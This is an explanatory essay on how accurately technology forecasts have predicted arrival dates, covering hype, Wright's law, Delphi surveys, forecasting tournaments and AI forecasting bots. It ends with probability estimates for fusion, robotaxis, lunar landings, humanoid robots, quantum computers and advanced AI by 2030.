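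Brown and Michael's main example is transplanting animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, new ways to alter pigs' genes seemed likely to stop the human body from rejecting pig organs. A leading British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael later interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and a patients' representative, most of whom saw these hopes as naive in hindsight. One researcher recalled heart surgeons who talked as if everyone would automatically get a pig's heart at fifty. Another blamed the need to raise money, saying that "the pressure is to hype", and expected stem cells to disappoint people in the same way.

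The interviews suggest that the people who work closest to the experiments are the most aware of what could go wrong. But a scientist who is cautious in the laboratory may be confident in front of investors. The interviews were few, and people may misremember what they once expected. The forecast date was certainly too early, though, since formal trials of pig kidneys began only in 2025.

Reporters have their own reasons to prefer early dates. A headline with a single nearby year is more exciting than one that says "some time between 2030 and 2060". Brown and Michael observe that scientific institutions and journalists also often present a result as a "breakthrough", which hides the long work before and after it.

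The forecast dates the public hears can be too early even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose five companies are developing the same product, and their estimates of when it will be ready are right on average but typically off by about three years in either direction. An investor who always backs the company with the earliest date will pick a date that is, on average, about three and a half years too early. The public hears most about the companies that raised money, so it hears the most optimistic forecasts.

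A promise can also help bring about the progress it describes. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Congress paid for it, and NASA succeeded with five months to spare. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls Moore's law the most successful example of progress that matched past promises. The number of components on a chip doubled every 18 to 24 months for almost 40 years, partly because chipmakers and their suppliers planned for the next doubling. In both cases the promise attracted money and people, and the work turned out to be possible. Carmakers' promises of driverless cars also attracted billions, but the cars were late.

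Incentives can't be the whole explanation. The thesis students had nothing to gain from an early date, and Kahneman and Tversky say that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it. SpaceX had strong reasons to exaggerate how often Falcon 9 would fly, yet its yearly targets were close. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an early date from a company such as Helion is a sales pitch or a sincere mistake.

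### Do people expect breakthroughs within their own lifetimes?

A popular theory holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine called this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched in every case, but nobody kept the data.

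Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

A later analysis supports them. If the theory were right, a 30-year-old would expect a wait of about 50 years and a 60-year-old about 20, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 in a later version of the same data, which is practically zero. People may still be more biased about technologies that could save them from death, such as the mind-copying that Maes studied.

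Armstrong and Sotala's better-known finding did not survive. They reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, and that about a third of both groups' dates were 16 to 25 years away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, rather than whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

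| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Each group contains few predictions, but the groups no longer look alike. The people trying to build human-level AI expected it soonest. Their hopes or need for funding may have influenced them, but people who already thought AI was close also had more reason to join the field.

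### When a missed date is not a mistake

A median date is one by which the forecaster thinks the technology has a 50% chance of maturing. Technologies should therefore miss about half of an honest forecaster's median dates, and if they never miss one, the dates are too late.

An unbiased forecaster who names the most likely arrival date should usually be too early, because a project can run late by much more than it can finish early. Suppose that a technology has an even chance of arriving within 10 years, and that its possible arrival times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape with a long tail of late dates. With a moderate spread (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale), the most likely arrival time is 7.8 years, but the technology has only a 31% chance of arriving by then.

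The thesis students finished by their best-estimate dates 30% of the time, so from that result alone, they could have been naming the dates they thought most likely. The experiment with everyday tasks makes this explanation much less convincing, because those students said they were 74% certain of their predictions but were right only half that often.

When forecasts come without probabilities, the best evidence of bias is a long series of misses with few early arrivals. If each of 20 independent forecasts has an even chance of being late, as a median date should, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or more will be late. Brooks judged that none of the 18 driverless-car forecasts on his list that were due by the end of 2025 had come true. If those forecasts had been independent medians, the odds against all 18 failing would have been about 262,000 to 1. But the companies all faced the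 same technical problem, and if their forecasts were equivalent to only three independent ones, there would be a one in eight chance of them all failing. Nissan and Ford announced their dates without probabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether their engineers thought those dates were likely or only possible.

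## Which forecasting methods have worked best?

Extending past cost trends has the best measured record, but it works only for technologies that are already on sale. No method has a comparable record of dating the arrival of something nobody has sold yet. The main approaches start from different information and produce different kinds of answer:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
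| Trend extrapolation | Years of data on cost or performance | A future cost, with a range |
| Delphi survey | A panel of experts | A median date, with the spread of opinion |
| Reference-class forecasting | The results of similar past projects | A base rate, or a typical delay or overrun |
| Tournament or market | Many forecasters and a clear resolution criterion | A probability |

### Trend extrapolation

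In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubles. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is:

Cost = a × Q⁻ᵇ

Here Q is cumulative output (the number of units made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling, and after ten doublings it is about 11% of what it was (0.8¹⁰).

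Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output, so a forecaster who wants a date also has to predict production. Ten doublings of cumulative output, a 1,024-fold increase, take 20 years if it doubles every two years and 50 if it doubles every five. Combining Wright's law with official projections for solar power, which were too low, would have produced cost forecasts that were too high. Moore's law avoids this problem because its general form depends only on time: the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year.

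Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each year in the data, they fitted each law to earlier costs only and compared its predictions with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based on yearly output did worse at short horizons. They dropped another law from the comparison because it fitted the past well but forecast badly.

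The two leading laws perform alike because production of most of these technologies grew by a roughly constant percentage a year. Cumulative output then doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. The two laws usually erred in the same direction, so their agreement adds little evidence that a forecast is right. Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

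Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and the shocks accumulate. The variance of the forecast error (its average squared size) grows roughly as:

Variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

Here s is the typical size of a yearly shock, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, t, comes from future shocks, which would make the forecast uncertain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The second, t²/m, comes from misjudging the trend. The effect of that mistake grows with every year of the forecast, but more past data makes the mistake smaller.

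| Years ahead | Variance with 5 past changes | Variance with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 s² | 6.25 s² |
| 10 | 30 s² | 15 s² |
| 20 | 100 s² | 40 s² |

Farmer and Lafond checked the model against 6,391 forecasts of past costs for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the basic model predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. A version of the model that allowed for this matched the errors well. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

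Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. Modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. They gave a probability of only about 5% that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2024, their method gives a central estimate of about 27 cents and a 95% range of roughly 6 cents to $1.25. Modules sold for around 10 cents on the world market that year, which is inside the range but well below the central estimate. The wide range reflects real uncertainty, but it would not have helped a manufacturer much in deciding whether to build a factory.

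These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting the cost of a young technology doesn't know whether it will show such improvement.

The forecaster's assumptions also matter. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to rockets and projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040, assuming that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. If cumulative payload grows at about the same rate, the projection implies that the cost falls by around 60% each time cumulative payload doubles, which is a very steep decline to assume for 15 years. *The structure of technological learning*,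 a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that projections with the same learning rate can differ greatly depending, for example, on whether manufacturers in one region learn from production in another.

### Cost models against experts

Meng and colleagues (2021) compared cost models with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists to estimate future costs and how uncertain those estimates are. They checked both methods against 2019 costs for six energy technologies, using estimates experts had given in earlier years and forecasts that applied Wright's and Moore's laws to past data. Overall, the models' ranges included the actual cost much more often, and their central estimates were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies.

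Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Neither Wright's law nor expert judgment can predict when a technology with no sales history, such as fusion power, will mature. Wright's law needs a series of costs and a count of units sold, and fusion has neither. Even a reliable curve would only show how the cost falls after the first plant, not when the first plant will work. Experts can always give a number, but *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that they have been especially poor at estimating the costs of new technologies.

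The same study describes a partial solution by Sievert and colleagues (2024). They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site, then used the answers to choose a learning rate from similar technologies. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The method could help estimate how quickly fusion plants would get cheaper, but the forecaster would still have to guess the starting cost and date.

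### Delphi surveys

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1960s because the loudest person often wins a discussion and people dislike changing their minds in front of colleagues. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, explains the procedure with the example of a crewed Mars landing:

1. Each expert gives a date, without knowing who else is on the panel.
2. The organisers show everyone the range of dates and ask those at the extremes for their reasons.
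3. The experts read these reasons and may revise their dates or argue against them.
4. The organisers send out the new arguments and the group's current view, and ask for final dates.

The first published study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), collected answers from 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels each answered four questionnaires over several months. One panel predicted when people would widely accept drugs that change the personality. Its median answer moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1984–2050 to 1980–2000. The organisers reworded the question along the way and some panel members changed, so it is unclear how much the arguments persuaded anyone. Experts can also come to agree more closely without their forecasts becoming more accurate.

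Some evidence suggests that the Delphi procedure helps. In experiments that RAND ran in 1968, anonymous feedback improved a group's estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them worse. But *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also a RAND report, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

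Gordon later listed some of the 1964 study's successes and failures, without calculating an overall success rate. The successes included organ transplants, automatic translation and oral contraceptives. Oral contraceptives were an easy forecast because the pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. The failures included fusion power, limited weather control and a Mars landing. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future*, adds that the panel expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, about 80 years later than it did.

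Gordon's list mostly shows whether the experts correctly predicted that something would happen. When Mullins also required the predicted date to be close, expert forecasts like these did worse than trend analysis.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record of Delphi surveys. It has run one about every five years since 1971, each looking 30 years ahead, and the number of topics grew from 644 in the first to 1,149 in the fifth. As Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions*, explains, expert panels later judged whether each topic in the first five surveys had been "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". They put about 70% in the first two groups. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows how each survey stood roughly 20 years after experts answered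 it:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate depends mostly on how one counts partly realised topics. For the 1992 survey, it is 68% if they count in full, 39% if they count as half and 10% if they don't count. A topic was partly realised if some of its content had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others. This definition could be generous. For example, the panels judged that space tourism had been partly realised by the end of 2009, when seven tourists had paid to go into orbit, and they gave the same rating to artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process.

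The rates are also a poor measure of timing, because the panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones. Some topics were not yet due after 20 years, so the rates understate the surveys' accuracy. The fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% doesn't show that the experts got worse. They expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to arrive soon, but less than 2% of those in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about widespread use, which is harder to judge and was often rated "partially realized".

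Forecasts about information technology were often fully realised, while those about transport and energy did badly. Albright similarly found that forecasts about computing did best. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure, but cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport and space.

In these surveys, experts repeatedly pushed back their forecasts for some topics. In 1977 they expected a way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In 1982 they gave 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel, and in 1992 they gave 2007 or 2011, so the forecast date was always about 15 to 20 years away.

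They were also much too cautious about other medical and biological research. Experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In another survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo points out that a median hides the views of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

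### Reference-class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed reference-class forecasting as a procedure for applying Kahneman and Tversky's outside view. The forecaster collects similar completed projects, works out how far their costs or completion dates differed from the plans, and adjusts the new plan accordingly.

In 2004 British planners used this procedure for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million. Half of the past rail projects in the reference class had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The tram line therefore needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of covering its cost, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The promoters had estimated £320 million, including an allowance for risk. The city later changed its plans and opened a single shortened line for £776 million, so the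 corrected estimate can't be compared directly with the final cost. But the final cost suggests that even a correction based on past overruns can be too small.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with standard project-management techniques on real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of cost and duration. Those projects were much more ordinary than a fusion plant, so similar ones were easier to find.

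The same idea can give a rough probability that a promise will come true. By Brooks's count, none of the 18 driverless-car forecasts that were due by the end of 2025 succeeded. It would be rash to conclude that the next one has no chance. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

Probability of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2) = 1/20, or 5%

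The rule assumes that the forecaster considered every possible success rate equally likely before seeing any results. It also assumes that the cases are independent, but these were not, because the companies all faced the same technical problem. If their 18 forecasts carried only as much information as three independent ones, the estimate would be 1/5, or 20%. If all 18 reflected a single shared mistake and counted as one forecast, it would be 1/3.

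The choice of cases matters just as much. Counting two forecasts as successes under a more generous reading would raise the 5% to 15%. A forecaster who used SpaceX's yearly launch targets for Falcon 9 as the reference class would expect companies to come close to their goals. The 5% applies to a company meeting its announced deadline, not to the technology ever arriving, and driverless taxis arrived after most of the deadlines had passed.

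### Tournaments, markets and AI forecasters

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to questions with fixed resolution criteria. The organisers score these forecasts and often combine them. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

At horizons of a few months, market prices are very hard to beat. *The copier line* analyses ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people. Of 527 forecasters, 442 (84%) scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

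AI systems have also become very good at short-term questions. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and until mid-2025 the professionals were well ahead:

| Questions from | Professionals' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |

A year later, the professionals' lead over the bots had almost disappeared. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap had been similarly small that spring, when Metaculus scored 297 questions. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave that outcome about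 22% more probability than the bots did, and a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI systems about level with superforecasters. But superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, and reports that AI models have not equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients. The company admits that its sample is small, and it has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It also cites professional forecasters' large lead over AI in Metaculus's comparisons, though according to Wilson the spring and summer 2026 rounds no longer showed one.

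All these results concern events a few months away. For events about three years away, skilled forecasters' advantage already looks much smaller. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual superforecasters nor individual specialists did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Skill at forecasting a few months ahead is weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead. To predict whether a company will open a service by August, a forecaster can check whether it has permits, vehicles and staff. A 20-year forecast may depend on companies that don't exist yet and discoveries nobody has made. Finding and reading the latest news quickly gives a bot little advantage when the deadline is in 2046.

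Markets have an extra problem at long horizons because traders have to tie up their money. If a safe investment pays 4% a year, $1 in 20 years is worth only about 46 cents today. Unless the market pays interest, a 20-year contract on an event that is certain to happen would trade at less than half its payout, and anyone reading the price as a probability would conclude that the event was unlikely.

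Feedback on long-range forecasts is also much slower. The makers of the bots in Metaculus's spring tournament learned the answers to 297 questions within about five months and could use the results to improve their bots. A person who starts making 20-year forecasts at age 30 will see the first results at 50.

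## Which technologies are likely to mature by 2030?

By the end of 2030, driverless taxis will very probably be carrying paying passengers routinely in dozens of cities, and people will probably have walked on the Moon again. It is almost certain that there will be no fusion power stations, that nobody will have landed on Mars, and that fewer than one in ten American homes will have a robot. Advanced AI is the hardest to judge, because informed forecasts of when it will arrive differ by more than twenty years.

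The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely each technology is to reach two thresholds, a first demonstration and routine paid use, by December 31, 2030. They are based on the dates developers have given, outside forecasts and the steps that remain. A well-informed reader could reasonably put many of them 10 or 15 points higher or lower.

### Fusion, robotaxis, the Moon, Mars and air taxis

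Two forecasting sites have hosted questions about fusion that are close to these thresholds. The play-money market *Will we get fusion reactors before 2031?* was at 27% in April 2025. It resolves as yes if a reactor "has run continuously for at least 24 hours" at engineering breakeven, producing at least as much electricity as it uses. A companion market, *Will we get fusion reactors before 2030?*, fell from 20% that April to 17% in November. On Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* was December 2040 in late 2024, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before July 2033.

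China's official goal is to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. Its plan uses two launches, one for the crew's ship and one for the lander, which meet in orbit around the Moon, so it avoids the refuelling that Starship needs. In September 2025 Jim Bridenstine, a former head of NASA, told the Senate that the United States was highly unlikely to beat China there.

| Technology | Developer's date | Independent forecast | Main steps left | Demonstration by end of 2030 | Routine paid use by end of 2030 |
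|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion electricity | Helion: first operations in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems: early 2030s | 27% for breakeven before 2031 (play-money market, April 2025) | Net electricity, then reliability and cost | 20% | 1% |
| Robotaxis in 30 American cities | Waymo: 15 cities by October 2026 | 31% of Americans expect driverless cars to be common within five years (Gallup, October 2025) | Profit, less remote help | Done | 90% |
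| Americans on the Moon | NASA: early 2028 | Brooks (January 2026) doubted that the Starship plan would ever work | Refuelling in orbit (for Starship), lander tests | 50% | Under 1% |
| Chinese astronauts on the Moon | Before 2030 | Bridenstine (September 2025) expected China to land first | Uncrewed rehearsal, then the landing | 60% | Under 1% |
| People on Mars | Elon Musk (March 2025): 2029 at the earliest, 2031 more likely | Brooks (January 2026) doubted it would happen before 2040 | Refuelling, landing, keeping a crew alive, the return trip | Under 0.5% | 0% |
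| Air taxis | Joby and Archer: 2027 | Brooks (January 2026) judged Joby years away from a real service | Certification, landing sites, lower costs | Done | 70% for daily ticketed flights in one city, 10% for maturity |

Robotaxis need the fewest things to go right. Waymo started 2026 with five cities and could reach 30 by the end of 2030 even if it grew more slowly than it has so far. It could still fail if it has a crash like the one that ended Cruise, or if its parent company stops covering its losses. Gallup's figure is much lower because "commonly used" suggests far more cars than a taxi service in 30 cities would have.

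NASA's planned landing date leaves almost three years to spare, but that date has slipped by four years since 2019. If the American and Chinese programmes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%.

Only one efficient launch window to Mars opens before the cut-off, around the end of 2028, and the next opens in early 2031. A crew would have to leave in the 2028 window with the first cargo ships, before any Starship had landed on Mars.

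Air taxis are more likely to enter service by 2030 than to mature. EHang, Joby and Archer could each begin daily flights in one city, but making those flights affordable will probably take longer.

### Turning Helion's date into a probability

A forecaster can adjust a developer's promised date by applying the record of similar promises and then updating on what the developer has done since. Helion, for example, promises that its Orion plant will begin operating in 2028. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2030, Orion will have sent more electricity to the grid than it has drawn, which allows two extra years.

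Insiders' confidence is a poor guide to whether a technology will arrive on time, so their promises shouldn't be taken at face value. A comment on *Will Helion's Polaris fusion reactor produce net electricity by Jan 1st, 2025?* quotes a prediction by Sam Altman, Helion's leading investor, that the company had an 85% chance of getting more energy out of deuterium-tritium fuel than it put in by 2024. Helion has published no such result. If it didn't achieve this, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.72.

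Three earlier promises by builders of fusion machines can supply a base rate. Helion aimed for a net energy gain by 2017, the National Ignition Facility for ignition by 2012, and ITER for a first plasma in 2016. None succeeded within two years of the promised date. With zero successes in three cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4.

The next step is to ask how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if Orion were going to succeed than if it were not. Helion has its two state licences, which allow it to move on to building the generator part of the plant (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). It also raised $500 million in its latest funding round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). But no published result shows that its Polaris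 prototype has produced net electricity, and Neuhauser found that the company had softened its wording about 2028.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if Orion succeeds by 2030 | Chance of seeing it if Orion doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and money in hand | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| No published net electricity from Polaris | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Softer wording about 2028 | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |

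Multiplying the odds by these ratios gives:

1/4 × 1.5 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14%. The completed steps alone would have raised the estimate from 20% to 27%, but the other two pieces of evidence lower it.

The ratios are guesses, but the base rate affects the estimate most. Someone who thinks that a company on course for 2030 would almost certainly have shown net electricity by now might lower the 50% to 25%, which would give an estimate of about 8%. Starting from even odds instead of the base rate would give 40%. The base rate comes from only three cases, all well known partly because they were late. On the other hand, all three were promises about experiments, which should be easier to keep than a promise to supply the grid.

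The table gives fusion 20% because another developer might succeed, or Helion might produce net electricity without supplying the grid.

### Humanoid robots

Companies are promising humanoid robots for factories and homes. Brooks cites a manufacturer's chief executive who said the robots would be in 10% of American households by 2030. Musk is more optimistic still, expecting at least 100 million worldwide within five years, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026).

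Even on an optimistic view of their growth, factories could not make enough robots for either forecast to come true. Ten percent of American households is about 13 million homes. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America projection that worldwide shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, they will total about 2.4 million robots over the five years. Even if each robot went to a different American home, they would reach less than 2% of households. JPMorgan expects American production to reach only 300,000–400,000 by 2030 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*).

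Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast from a small base. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, cited by EconoTimes, estimated that companies sold 36,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. But this count includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 were full-size robots of the kind forecasts usually describe.

Many of the robots sold do little work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes the founder of a robotics company who estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. The American company Agility Robotics has one of the longest commercial records, yet its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362.

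Agility's robots have moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024. A person moving one tote a minute would move as many in about ten months of full-time work. Agility lists three robots there, but neither it nor the warehouse operator, GXO, publishes how many hours they took. GXO's chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids but expects to in a couple of years. GXO is nevertheless expanding to two more sites in 2027, which suggests it takes the technology seriously.

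Brooks predicts that robots in use will have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands until after 2036. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company sold thousands that had arms but no legs. He thinks developers today are collecting the wrong data and trying to teach their robots the wrong thing. People constantly use touch, for example to find a key in a pocket, and videos of their hands don't record what they feel.

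His other objection is about safety. A walking robot has to keep its motors running to stay upright, so the usual emergency button, which cuts the power, could make it fall on someone. Lighter robots do less damage, but they can't support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs promoters have in mind.

Brooks goes too far when he says the robots have shown no practical work. Agility's robots had been moving totes for more than a year when he wrote that. He also called the grasping in demonstration videos painfully slow, but Nexithon Technologies describes a Chinese robot that completed 2,283 factory tasks in eight hours without an error, or about one every 13 seconds. But these jobs are narrow and repetitive, and a kitchen is much less predictable.

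His argument will soon be tested in homes. The American-Norwegian company 1X planned to deliver its NEO robot to its first American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that remote operators will control it for some tasks at first, which raises privacy concerns. The robot's new hands have touch sensors, which partly addresses the objection about touch. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that good hardware still needs reliable autonomy.

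The head of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree expects a turning point when a robot can enter an unfamiliar home and succeed at about 80% of tasks after a simple command (Jungco, 2026, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'*). Somebody will probably demonstrate such a robot by the end of 2030 (60%), since AI is improving so quickly. But a robot that succeeds 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of completing ten chores without a failure, so few families would find it reliable enough.

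Humanoid robots are likely to be in routine paid use in factories and warehouses by 2030 (70%), though some may have wheels. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to widen to include robots with wheels, as the meaning of "self-driving car" widened to include taxis. The chance that 10% of American homes will have a humanoid by 2030 is well below 1%.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1 and can be linked in ways that ordinary bits cannot. This allows far faster methods for certain problems, such as the one the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994 for splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Much of the internet's traffic is protected by encryption that relies on this task being hard. But qubits make frequent errors, so a useful general-purpose machine has to combine many physical qubits to make each reliable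 "logical" qubit.

Several companies have set target dates for error-corrected quantum computers. In June 2025 IBM announced that in 2029 it would deliver Starling, a machine that can perform 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, followed by one with 2,000 logical qubits in 2033. Since 2021 Google has been aiming to build a useful error-corrected computer by 2029. IBM's record is better than most in this field. In 2020 it promised a chip with more than 1,000 physical qubits in 2023, and it delivered one in December 2023, although adding physical qubits was easier than making them work together without errors.

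Specialists gave lower odds for quantum computers that can break encryption. In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, 32 experts estimated the chance that by 2034 a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, in 24 hours or less. Their average estimate was 19% to 34%, depending on how one interprets their answers. The chance by 2030 must be lower, since it allows four fewer years.

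These forecasts are compatible, because Starling could arrive on time and still be far too small to break RSA-2048. In 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney calculated that breaking it would take about 1,400 logical qubits and billions of operations.

Brooks is sceptical about general-purpose quantum computers and expects the successful quantum machines of the next decade to be analogue. These directly imitate a particular physical system, such as the electrons in a material, instead of running step-by-step programs. He points out that a quantum computer factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001, and that by late 2024 the largest number factored by one had only 35 bits. He suggests that at this rate it could take 500 years to reach the 1,024 bits of the smallest commercial encryption keys. If the number of bits kept growing by the same amount each year, it would take more than 700.

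That extrapolation is probably misleading, because progress need not be gradual. Without error correction, errors build up and prevent a quantum computer from factoring larger numbers, but a machine with enough logical qubits could factor numbers of many different sizes. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, has compared demanding slightly larger factorisations to asking the Manhattan Project for a small nuclear explosion in 1943. In late 2025 he saw a real possibility that a fault-tolerant machine would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election.

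Brooks also doubts that anyone could invent a new method of error correction, test it and put it into large-scale production within ten years. But developers may not need a new one. In December 2024 Google showed that an existing method works better as the logical qubit gets larger, with each increase in size roughly halving the error rate. The mathematician Gil Kalai has a more basic objection, that noise will prevent large machines from ever working. Google's result is evidence against this, but it concerned a single logical qubit used as a memory.

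There is about an even chance that someone will demonstrate a machine like Starling by the end of 2030, and perhaps a 5% chance that a quantum computer will break RSA-2048 by then. Customers already rent quantum computers over the internet, mostly for experiments. Their use should count as routine only when customers pay because the machine solves their problem better than an ordinary computer would, and the chance of that by 2030 is about 15%.

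### Advanced AI

Chatbots and coding assistants are already mature products, so the open question is when AI will match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters use several terms for this, often "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and define them differently.

| Forecaster | Term | Meaning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
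| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |

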